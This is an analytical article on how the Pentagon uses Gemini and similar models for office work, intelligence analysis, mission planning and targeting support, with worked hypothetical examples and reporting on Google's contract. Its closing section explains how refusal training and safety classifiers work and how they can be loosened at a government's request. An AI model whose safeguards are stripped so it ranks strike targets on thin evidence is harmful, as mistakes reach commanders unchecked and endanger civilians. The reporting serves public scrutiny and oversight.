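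Rogelberg wrote that "the jury is out" on whether the work was any good, and the Pentagon did not answer her request for comment. She also cited a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, but the findings she described concern privacy and false information across government, not how much time staff saved with GenAI.mil.

It is harder still to tell whether the work became cheaper. Saving an hour saves money only if the Pentagon pays for fewer hours or the employee does something else useful in that time. Glassman said that the department had lost good people through a resignation programme and that the pressure on staffing was "not going away", so some of the hours Gemini saved probably went into covering for the people who left. The Pentagon also has to pay for training, software and computing. Harper reported that Stanley said in September he was worried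 about computing capacity and wanted to match models more carefully to each job to cut running costs.

### The official who works faster at home

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal, with the same clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with the work at OpenAI gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the Pentagon's own news service, that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing answers may help users catch mistakes when the models disagree, but companies train the models on much of the same public text, so they can share errors and their agreement is less reassuring.

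Less than two weeks later, an official with access to the portal described its limits to Vincent. The official, who pays for Claude at home, claimed to do in 20 minutes with it what would take four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to access GenAI.mil through an API, build agents or use the portal inside an email inbox.

The complaint about agents seems to contradict six months of official announcements. The Pentagon had launched Agent Designer in March, and in July members of its task force had taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents. The official may not have known about the tool, may have lacked access to it, or may have meant something more powerful. The Pentagon's examples are mostly agents that turn documents and data into other documents. Without an API or a connection to email, staff can't build an agent that reads incoming messages, looks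 up a record in another system and prepares a reply unless someone copies text back and forth. If the official meant that kind of agent, both the complaint and the announcements could be right.

The claim of working twelve times faster at home is one anonymous person's estimate, and the tasks may not have been equivalent. Another official told Vincent they used AI for "anything I can" but admitted it was imperfect. The first person's complaint is still a useful check on the official numbers, because they would count as a GenAI.mil user after logging in even once, despite finding the portal far less useful than a consumer subscription.

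The portal's lack of an API also makes it a poor guide to the classified deal, which may let engineers build Gemini into other software.

### What office use can tell us about lethal decisions

In his June talk, Michael said that GenAI.mil was for "the average employee" and not, at this level, for "the warfighters in Central Command", the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East. According to DefenseScoop, he also said that a specialist group still drew up target lists "independent of AI", although AI could help decide when to strike a target that people had chosen. The portal's popularity doesn't show that Gemini is involved in such decisions or would be good at them.

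But office use shapes the habits of people who may later use such models for more dangerous work. Glassman told DefenseScoop in April that he had used the portal every day for five months and could not recall ever regretting it. Officials at Joint Base San Antonio noted that the tool reminds users to double-check all its output, but someone who has checked a hundred memos and found no serious errors will probably check the next one less carefully.

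For most memos, that is reasonable. If Gemini puts the wrong date on a travel form, a clerk sends it back and the traveller learns to check the dates. If it gets the location of an ammunition depot wrong and nobody notices, people may die before anyone can correct the file. The officer who signed it may never find out, particularly if the strike destroys the evidence. Months of good results with paperwork are therefore weak evidence that a model can be trusted with a target file, though they may still make an officer more likely to accept its advice without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

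Service members who spoke to DefenseScoop worried about using AI for unclassified work such as the safety worksheet for a rifle range or a weather analysis before a drone flight, where a mistake could injure someone. Mistakes in the risk assessments that Google Cloud advertised at the launch could be just as serious. The Pentagon sorts its networks by how secret their information is, so a mistake on an unclassified network isn't necessarily harmless.

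## How does a language model help with intelligence analysis and mission planning?

Intelligence analysis and mission planning are closer to the office work on GenAI.mil than the other military uses that reporters linked to Gemini. Both involve reading many documents to write new ones, which a language model can speed up. Analysts tell planners what the enemy has and where, and planners use that information to decide what units will do.

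The best public description of language models doing this work is about the Maven Smart System, whose language-model tools ran on Anthropic's Claude until 2026.

### The language-model tools in Maven

Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such software his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are a rough estimate, but they explain why the military wanted the system. Conventional software does much of the gathering, and computer-vision models label objects in images. Language models process text and let users ask questions in plain English.

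CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that names three of these tools:

- Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. An analyst could give it a week of reports and ask which ones mention a particular unit.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools, so an assistant could look up fuel stocks as well as answer from a file.
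- Maven Logic lets people build, test and release functions that use a language model without writing code. One function might put every incoming report into the same five-line format.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which are proposed plans for carrying out a mission. He also said the models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

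Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described a more modest role for Claude in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* She said it worked like a chatbot on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons. A chatbot can still do most of what Batir listed, because a course of action is written as text before anyone carries it out.

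Gemini may now be one of Claude's replacements. In October 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that users building AI applications choose among these models. Because Sankar was explaining what had replaced Claude, his statement is better evidence than anything from April that Gemini does this work. But he was speaking about the whole department, which already had Gemini on GenAI.mil, and he did not mention any task Gemini had been given.

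Kahn pointed out that when the model changes, users will check for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. This could affect many people, since Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

### Forty reports about a bridge

In an invented example, a brigade wants to move its tanks across a river, and its commander asks whether the town bridge can carry them. Forty reports mention the bridge, but the claim that it can carry tanks goes back to one captured truck driver, who told his interrogator that he had heard it from a cousin on the repair crew. The interrogator wrote at the top of the report that the driver's reliability was unknown. An analyst asks a language model for one paragraph on the bridge.

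Software first collects the reports from every database it can reach, perhaps using search terms the model has written. The analyst never sees anything in the databases it can't reach, so the risk at this step is that relevant information is left out. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators examining the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, found such a failure, in which an analyst's note was missed and systems did not exchange data.

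The next step is retrieval. The software cuts the reports into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the analyst's question and passes the closest matches, say twenty, to the model. The analyst no longer reads the rest. An old engineering survey with the bridge's actual load limit may not be among the twenty because the bridge is listed there as "structure 14". Cutting up the reports also separates the driver's claim on page three from the interrogator's warning on page one, so the model may never receive the warning.

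The model then translates the driver's words, and the analyst doesn't read the original. Some languages mark hearsay in their grammar. Turkish, for example, has a verb ending for events the speaker knows of only indirectly. A translator has to add a word like "apparently" to keep that meaning in English, and if the model leaves it out, the translation presents a rumour as fact.

When the model summarises the twenty passages, it can easily drop qualifications, because the paragraph still reads well without them. If the analyst asked for a load limit, the model may also invent a plausible figure, such as "70 tonnes", that appears in none of the reports. She can catch an invented figure by searching the reports for it, but a missing qualification is harder to catch because the paragraph contains no sign of it.

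The analyst asks whether other sources agree, and the model finds two, a liaison officer's note and a daily intelligence digest. Both repeat the driver's account. An analyst who read all three might notice that each mentions the same cousin, but the model reports that three sources agree, so she has no reason to check where each got its information.

A model looking for patterns might compare six weeks of vehicle counts from drone images and conclude that heavy traffic has resumed. The analyst would see this trend without the images. The conclusion would be wrong, even with every count correct, if the drones had flown twice as often in the last three weeks and most of the vehicles were vans.

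Finally, the model drafts the assessment: "Repair crews have reopened the bridge, which can carry tanks." US intelligence agencies use standard terms for uncertainty, such as "likely" for a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. A model can write "likely" because the word is common in such sentences, even if no one has estimated a probability. It can also leave the word out, as it did here. By this point the analyst has read only one paragraph, which doesn't mention the driver.

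Software can reduce these errors by linking each sentence to its source and keeping the source's reliability grade attached to the claim. The links help only if the analyst opens them, and she has less reason to do so if the paragraph seems complete. In some cases, there may be no analyst at this stage. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven would send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that no human hands had touched, according to 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir’s Maven AI as a core military system*. He was describing one template, which may not involve a language model.

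People make all of these mistakes too, and sometimes nobody would look at the material without a machine to summarize it. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Using AI to sort through that much material is easier to justify than relying on its summary of forty reports about a bridge that a brigade is about to drive tanks over, because an analyst can read forty reports in a day.

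### From the paragraph to the plan

The brigade's planners start by stating the objective. Their commander has written two pages explaining that he wants to cut off an enemy battalion before it can withdraw, and that crossing the river is one way to do it. The model condenses this to "cross the river by dawn on Thursday", which leaves out his reason for crossing. Planners who work from that summary may never consider blocking the battalion's road with artillery.

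The planners then list their forces and limits, such as tanks, fuel, engineers and time. The Pentagon wants Maven to do more of this. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the Iran war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. A model can fill in such a list far faster than officers can by telephoning each unit, but the planners no longer hear a supply officer mention that half the fuel trucks are under repair. In the example, the assessment is shortened to "Town bridge: open, carries tanks," so the plan now states the driver's doubtful claim as fact.

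The model generates three courses of action. Course A uses the town bridge, B uses a floating bridge that the brigade's engineers would build downstream, and C uses a shallow crossing a long drive to the north. At this step, the model can leave out a good option or propose one that breaks a limit on the list, and planners who did not work through the alternatives themselves may not notice. Other software can check distances and fuel, but it won't flag the line about the bridge, because that line is part of the data it checks against.

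The planners compare the options in a table. Course A gets the best score because it is four hours faster and needs the least equipment. Both advantages depend on the driver's cousin, but the table contains only scores for speed, risk and fuel, so the planners don't see this.

The model then turns course A into orders for each battalion. Since the bridge is supposedly open, the engineers and their floating bridge are assigned to another brigade. The tank crews arrive at 4 a.m., find a cracked pier, and have no other way across. A drone flight or a visit by two engineers could have revealed the crack the day before, and the commander would probably have ordered one if the assessment had included the words "one second-hand source, unconfirmed".

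Something similar happened before the Minab strike, according to Just Security, when an outdated label on a building went into the strike plan without being checked against current images. The label came from a database, so information about how old or doubtful a fact is can get lost even without a language model. A model makes the problem harder to spot because it rewrites the fact in confident prose at each step.

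### What the Air Force's experiments measured

The US Air Force has compared people planning with and without AI in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It held three in Las Vegas in 2025. The participants were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, and software teams wrote tools for them. The Air Force has not named the companies or said which tools used language models, so the results concern AI planning tools in general and may not involve Gemini.

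In the first experiment, four companies and a military coding team built tools to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force said the tools made decisions seven times faster, doubled the number of problems people could handle and tripled the number of valid solutions.

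In July, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Henley gives the Air Force's own account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". One company's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem.

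Maj. Gen. Robert Claude was less positive about the same experiment. He said that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, against three in 16 minutes for human staff, but that not all of the tools' plans would work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, also said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

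The general's criticism and the Air Force's claim about accuracy can both be true, because the human plans contained errors too. But even with the same error rate, a tool that makes 30 times as many recommendations can be riskier, because it makes 30 times as many bad ones and subtle errors take an expert to find.

Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold speed gain from the general's figures, while Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop the gain was 16-fold. The two estimates may cover different parts of the process.

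The third experiment, in September, was the closest to mission planning. The tools had to generate whole courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the people's plans.

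Ohlund listed reasons to be cautious about this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and most participants had trained for air operations, not ones that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had cleaned up the briefing data so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for real use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out.

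The September simulation also could not fully include weather, which was the general's example of what the tools got wrong in July. Staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. The 97 per cent figure is therefore of little use in judging whether the developers had fixed that problem.

The people and the tools also worked from the same briefing of about 20 pages, and Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations. That is encouraging, but the experiment only tested planning from a small, well-prepared set of facts. If the briefing had wrongly said the town bridge was open, a plan to cross it could have passed as viable. The results support using AI to draft options quickly from sound facts, but the experiment did not measure how often a model would introduce a false fact while preparing the briefing.

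In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool. The first identified things on the battlefield, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports one battle manager's claim that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time that one used to take. Errors can compound when tools are combined. If each were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73 per cent of the time, unless a person caught the mistakes. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley described a later DASH experiment as a success but gave no figures for speed or validity.

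### Choosing from someone else's list

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that he wants computers to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". A commander can choose freely from a menu and still have little influence over the result. In the bridge example, nobody pressures the brigade commander to pick course A, but the artillery option is missing, the table puts speed first, and course C is so slow that it makes A look even better. If the planners had scored the options by how much they depended on unconfirmed reports, he might well have chosen B.

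Human staffs shape decisions this way too, sometimes on purpose. A commander who has worked with his chief of staff for a year knows which plans she tends to favour, and can ask why she dropped one. Some of the July tools gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. But a language model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not reflect what produced the ranking.

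A longer list of options does not solve this if the commander sees only the top few. If software generates 300 options and shows him three, it has already filtered out the other 297. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* quotes Ohlund as saying that a human "on the loop" will "just make some final decisions" after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. Ohlund's use of the term differs from the usual one in that a person still makes the decisions, though with much less left to decide.

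A commander can take back some of this influence by setting the criteria before seeing any options, or by having one officer write a plan without the software. The commander can also ask which facts the leading option depends on and where each came from. In the example, those questions would lead to the truck driver within minutes.

All of that takes time, and saving time is the main reason to buy the software. Stan reported that, according to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it with AI in four hours. Palantir sells the system, so this is probably a favourable example. Four hours for 1,000 strikes averages about 14 seconds each, which is not long enough to open a source report and read the warning at the top, though the planner may handle similar strikes in groups.

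## How does a language model support targeting, and can it identify targets?

A language model can help with most of the work that leads to a strike, because much of that work is reading, comparing and writing. It can also identify a target, in that it can state what a building or vehicle probably is and give reasons. Under US military doctrine, people still have to check that statement and approve the attack. How well their approval works as a check depends partly on how many of the earlier steps software has done.

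### From detection to strike

The basic US guide to targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). It divides the work into six phases, from setting objectives to assessing the damage, and the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), an instruction from June, uses the same six. For targets that appear at short notice, staff follow a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For a warehouse that an analyst suspects is an ammunition depot, the steps are roughly these:

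1. Find. A drone films trucks arriving at the warehouse every night.
2. Identify. Analysts work out the warehouse's exact position and what it is.
3. Build the file. Analysts open an electronic target folder and add images, intelligence, legal notes and the points that a weapon should hit.
4. Check it. A validation board or similar body decides whether the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own limits on using force. Staff also consult the no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies.
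5. Match a weapon. Specialists calculate which weapon would destroy the depot, and how many it would take.
6. Estimate civilian harm. A trained analyst estimates the damage each possible weapon would do to people and buildings nearby.
7. Approve. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list of targets to attack. If the expected harm to civilians passes a set threshold, the decision goes to the defence secretary or the president.
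8. Strike. A crew plans and carries out the attack, and has to call it off if the warehouse turns out not to be a lawful target.
9. Assess. Analysts study new images to judge the damage and whether to attack again.

The people on the board must decide whether to validate the target, the commander whether to approve the attack, and the crew whether to carry it out. The commander also decides beforehand which kinds of target matter. Software can do much of the remaining work. The Joint Chiefs encourage commanders to automate steps where possible and class the result as "decision support technology", but they also warn against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

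Target vetting, in which intelligence agencies review whether a commander's staff have described a target correctly, is the check most likely to catch a mistaken identification, but it is optional. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the agencies don't have enough analysts. Suppose the agencies can vet 50 targets a week. If a language model helps a staff nominate 500 targets a week instead of 100, the agencies can review only a tenth of them instead of half, so a larger share of any mistakes will reach the commander.

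The estimate of civilian harm also depends on people. Analysts qualify in a five-day course that includes 12 hours of practical exercises, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). US Central Command told Defense Daily that the method is not an algorithm and that its software needs direct input from trained analysts. A language model could still supply some of that input, for example by estimating how many people live beside the depot. If that estimate were a guess, the software's result would still look precise.

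### Seeing a truck and inferring a depot

Computer vision, one of two technologies that can help identify a target, finds objects in images. Developers train a vision model on many pictures in which people have marked and labelled the objects. Given a new frame of drone video, the model draws a box around each object it detects and assigns the object a label and a confidence score. The list of labels is usually fixed. A model trained to detect "truck" and "missile launcher" but not "milk tanker" will either miss a milk tanker or label it as one of the other two. Developers can measure how often this happens by testing the model on labelled pictures left out of its training.

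Gemini writes text rather than drawing boxes around objects, and it can use images and documents together. An analyst can give it a drone image, a translated phone call and three reports, and ask what a warehouse in the image is for. The model can sort this evidence, describe the building, rank it against other sites and recommend whether to add it to a target list. Its errors are harder to count because its answers are open-ended. A paragraph may be half right, or give sensible reasons for a wrong conclusion.

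The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes between a target's physical characteristics and its function. Sensors can detect physical characteristics, such as shape or heat. Function is harder to establish because people usually cannot observe it directly and must infer it, sometimes with a good deal of speculation.

A vision model identifies a target by recognising a type of object, such as a truck parked at a loading bay. A language model could do so by inferring from the trucks, the phone call and the guards at the gate that the warehouse holds ammunition. That inference is closer to what a commander wants to know, but it can go wrong at more points. Even if either model's answer is correct, the validation board still has to judge whether anyone may attack the warehouse.

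The Joint Chiefs define positive identification as identification that comes from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. Their examples are all ways of sensing the target, such as seeing it or picking up its electronic signals. A language model's inference from written reports also fits poorly with this definition. If Gemini labels the warehouse a depot based on two written reports, analysts have a reason to look more closely, but nobody has yet observed the warehouse itself.

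The strike on the school in Minab shows how much targeting depends on knowing what a building is used for. It killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A vision model could have outlined the building perfectly without preventing the strike, because the error was in an outdated label of the building's use. A language model might have caught the error if it had received a recent report mentioning the school, but it would probably have repeated the old label if that was all it had received.

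The two technologies can also work in sequence. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which software loaded detections from drone sensors into an AI agent, which produced recommendations. In a setup like that, the language model might receive only a line of text giving a label, a time and coordinates, without ever processing the picture. If the vision model mislabels a milk tanker as a missile launcher, the language model will reason as if the tanker were a launcher.

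### What Maven does, and how much faster it is

The Maven Smart System combines both technologies in one program. Industry sources told CSIS that its map now has many more data sources than the 179 it had in 2024. Vision models put a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video, and people can review the labels. A user selects a target, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could attack it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result in the same program.

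Much of the benefit comes from doing the work in one system. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff used to need eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. All combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, now use Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps expanded its own licences on 1 October.

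The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. This compares an exercise with a war, where the enemy hides and the data is worse. The 20 people presumably also depended on others outside the cell, such as those who trained the vision models. Even so, the difference is about a hundredfold, so some of it is probably real.

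CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment. Its figures for Maven's performance cover speed, staffing and the number of strikes, but not how often users chose the wrong target, so they cannot support that claim.

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026), a version of a Washington Post story, also gives the figure of 1,000. The Decoder, citing the Post, reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

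US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, but staff had probably prepared many of the target files months or years earlier, since under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine regional commands keep databases of targets for their war plans. The pace later fell. By the White House's count, which the Arms Control Association cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The drop is roughly what one would expect if they began with a stock of prepared targets, though commanders also had other reasons to attack hardest on the first day.

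The claim about language models has much less evidence behind it. In Manson's book *Project Maven*, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without explaining which steps the official meant or how anyone measured the gains.

Suppose a target takes ten hours, with eight hours for staff to prepare the file and two for people to review it. If a language model makes the preparation five times faster, the total falls to 3.6 hours, less than a threefold gain. For the whole process to be five times faster, it would have to take two hours, leaving only 24 minutes for the review. So if the official meant targeting from start to finish, either people were also reviewing faster or software had taken over some of the review.

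These figures all come from before the Pentagon replaced Claude, and it is still unclear whether Gemini now runs in Maven. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

### How much of the decision the model takes over

"Targeting support" can mean anything from editing a report to choosing a bomb. The table orders the possible roles by how much of the decision they take from people. Its last column shows where the reported uses of Gemini would fit, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon uses Gemini in these roles on classified networks.

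| Role | What the model does with the suspected depot | What people still decide | Reported Gemini uses that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing | Summarises six weeks of images and reports | Whether the warehouse might be a target | Intelligence analysis; data synthesis; agents for routine jobs |
| Nominating | Proposes the warehouse as a target | Whether the proposal is correct and lawful | Target identification |
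| Ranking | Places it 40th on a list of 300 | Whether to accept the order, and how far down to go | Help with decisions; mission planning, where the model would rank plans |
| Recommending a weapon | Suggests an aircraft and a bomb | Whether to accept the match and attack | Targeting support, in its broadest sense |
| Approving | Authorises the attack | Nothing, unless someone can still stop it | None |

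The evidence is strongest for describing, given the office work on GenAI.mil and Michael's plan for agents on classified networks. The only evidence for nominating is the December 2025 leak about the same portal. "Targeting support" is too vague to assign to one row because it could cover any of the first four. No report in the April coverage described Gemini choosing weapons or approving an attack.

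The Washington Post described Maven, when it was using Claude, as suggesting and prioritizing targets, which amounts to nominating and ranking them. The Decoder also cites the Guardian's report that Palantir's system recommends weapons, taking into account stocks and how each weapon performed against similar targets. But these reports describe the system as a whole. Palantir's ranking could come from conventional software, with Claude only explaining the results. That would fit Kahn's description of a chatbot on top of existing software, and Claude's own role would be closer to describing.

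According to the Guardian, the system also uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. This use is hard to place on the scale because the assessment is formally only advice, but it concerns validation, which the Joint Chiefs assign to a board of people. A lawyer who receives a file that already contains a legal assessment may check that assessment instead of making their own.

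Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. His statement rules out software approving strikes but leaves open its use for everything else. As a further safeguard against a bad choice of weapon, the U.S. Air Force's June instruction requires unit staff who adjust a weapon chosen by headquarters to send the change to the officer with authority over the attack before the mission. A model's recommendation at that stage would therefore need a second person's agreement.

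Ranking targets may determine more of the decision than its place on the scale suggests. The Joint Chiefs note that a draft target list can contain more targets than the available forces can attack, so staff draw a line below the ones they expect to reach. If the line falls at 30, a depot ranked 40th will probably survive the day without anyone having decided to spare it. If the model moves the depot up to 20th because of one misread report, a commander may approve it as part of a list without discussing it.

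Describing can have the same effect. An officer who reads "ammunition depot with nightly deliveries" has already been given the conclusion, even though the model hasn't formally proposed anything. The scale is still useful because each role leaves people with a different job. An analyst given a description has to form a view of the warehouse, while an analyst given a nomination has to find a reason to reject an existing view, usually in less time. The Pentagon is interested in nomination, the faster of the two. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one such tool in June, along with continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

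### Why a drone cannot carry Gemini

An unnamed Google researcher told Fortune that models like Gemini are currently too slow and too large to run directly on something like a drone (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

Large language models are hard to run on a small drone mostly because of the memory and power they need. A model with 200 billion adjustable numbers, at one byte each, takes up about 200 gigabytes before it processes any images. This normally requires several data-centre chips, which are heavy and use far more electricity than a small drone can spare. Speed also matters because the target may be moving. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 50 metres in the three seconds a model might need to answer. A small vision model can check many frames a second on a chip that a drone can carry, so it is much better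 suited to following the truck.

This makes Gemini a poor choice for the part of an autonomous weapon that has to find and follow a target by itself, particularly where an enemy is jamming radio links. But an autonomous weapon could still use Gemini if the model ran in a data centre and sent a target's location to an armed drone, which would then attack without human approval. A three-second delay would make no difference if the target were a building. The researcher was also talking about current models, and was more worried that permissive contracts signed now would cover more capable systems later.

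Targeting support avoids the problem because it produces a document for people to read. If a strike on a depot is planned for the next day, Gemini can take ten minutes to write the target file on a server thousands of kilometres away.

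## What does Google's contract say about human oversight?

Google and the Pentagon have not published the contract, so the public knows its wording mainly from a single source cited by The Information. Three of the reported clauses concern human oversight. One discourages some uses of Gemini without human supervision, another gives Google no role in military decisions and no veto over them, and the third commits Google to adjusting the model's safety settings when the government asks.

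### "Should not" and "appropriate"

Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the oversight clause, under which Google's models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". The words "including target selection" appear in brackets after "autonomous weapons". In eWeek's extract, the sentence begins "the parties agree", so it states what Google and the Pentagon both think and doesn't require either of them to do anything.

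Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that "should not" imposes "no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, he thinks the phrase signals that such a use would be unwelcome, but that going ahead would not breach the contract. He is probably right, since lawyers who want to create a duty normally write "shall" or "will". The unpublished parts of the contract could contain a definition that gives the sentence more force, but no reporting suggests that they do.

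Even with a firmer verb, much would depend on the word "appropriate". The clause rules out, or at least discourages, AI choosing targets only when it does so without appropriate human oversight, and the published wording doesn't specify who has to oversee what, at which step or how thoroughly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that a human need not be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. A commander might approve an area, a type of vehicle and a two-hour window, then leave armed drones to find and attack the vehicles. The commander would have exercised some control, but someone would have to decide whether it was enough, and the veto clause makes it very unlikely that Google would make that decision.

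Decision support with a human approver is much easier for the Pentagon to defend. Suppose Gemini proposes a warehouse as a target, an officer signs the file and a commander orders the strike. Even if "target selection" covers Gemini's proposal, the Pentagon can say there was oversight and control because two people could have stopped the attack. It could make the same argument if the officer signed after twenty seconds.

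The contract's wording could have been more precise. Axios reported in April that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, so that operators have at least a few seconds to think. Five seconds is far too short to check a target file, but an inspector could measure whether operators had that long. Google could have asked for a rule better suited to targeting, such as requiring the approving officer to see the original images as well as the model's summary. The Pentagon would probably have refused, because it had just broken with another supplier, Anthropic, over limits the company had set.

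### Who decides what is lawful?

The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Most military suppliers have no such right either. For example, a company that sells trucks to the Pentagon doesn't get to approve convoys. But AI companies usually keep more control, because they run the model themselves and can suspend customers who break their rules.

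The word "lawful" gives Google some grounds to object in principle, since it has not agreed to accept unlawful decisions. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers judge first whether an operation is lawful, and Google would have to find out about the operation before it could disagree. Bullock also noted that autonomous targeting and domestic mass surveillance can both be lawful in some circumstances. If the Pentagon let Gemini pick targets with very little supervision and its lawyers approved, Google could complain that the oversight was not appropriate, but the reported terms give it no way to act on the complaint.

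### What happens when Google changes a filter

The filter clause is the only one of the three that requires anyone to act. It requires Google to help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

Developers generally train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them until a refusal becomes the most probable reply. Separate programs called classifiers may also score each request and answer for dangerous content and block anything above a set threshold. Engineers can raise that threshold in minutes, but to change what the model itself refuses, they have to train it further or give it new standing instructions.

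The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses a request to rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). With looser settings, the same model might produce the ranking. Its answers would not necessarily be less accurate, since it would have the same evidence and could make the same mistakes. But a refusal would no longer stop the work, and any mistake in the ranking would reach an officer.

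Refusals are a crude way to protect civilians. Filters block requests by subject, without checking whether a warehouse is really a depot, so they stop both careful and careless target rankings. They might also block a planner who asks which bomb would spare a nearby clinic. The Pentagon therefore has a reasonable case for loosening filters that Google designed for the public. But training a model to comply almost every time could also make it less likely to refuse when the evidence is too thin to rank any targets, a refusal commanders should want.

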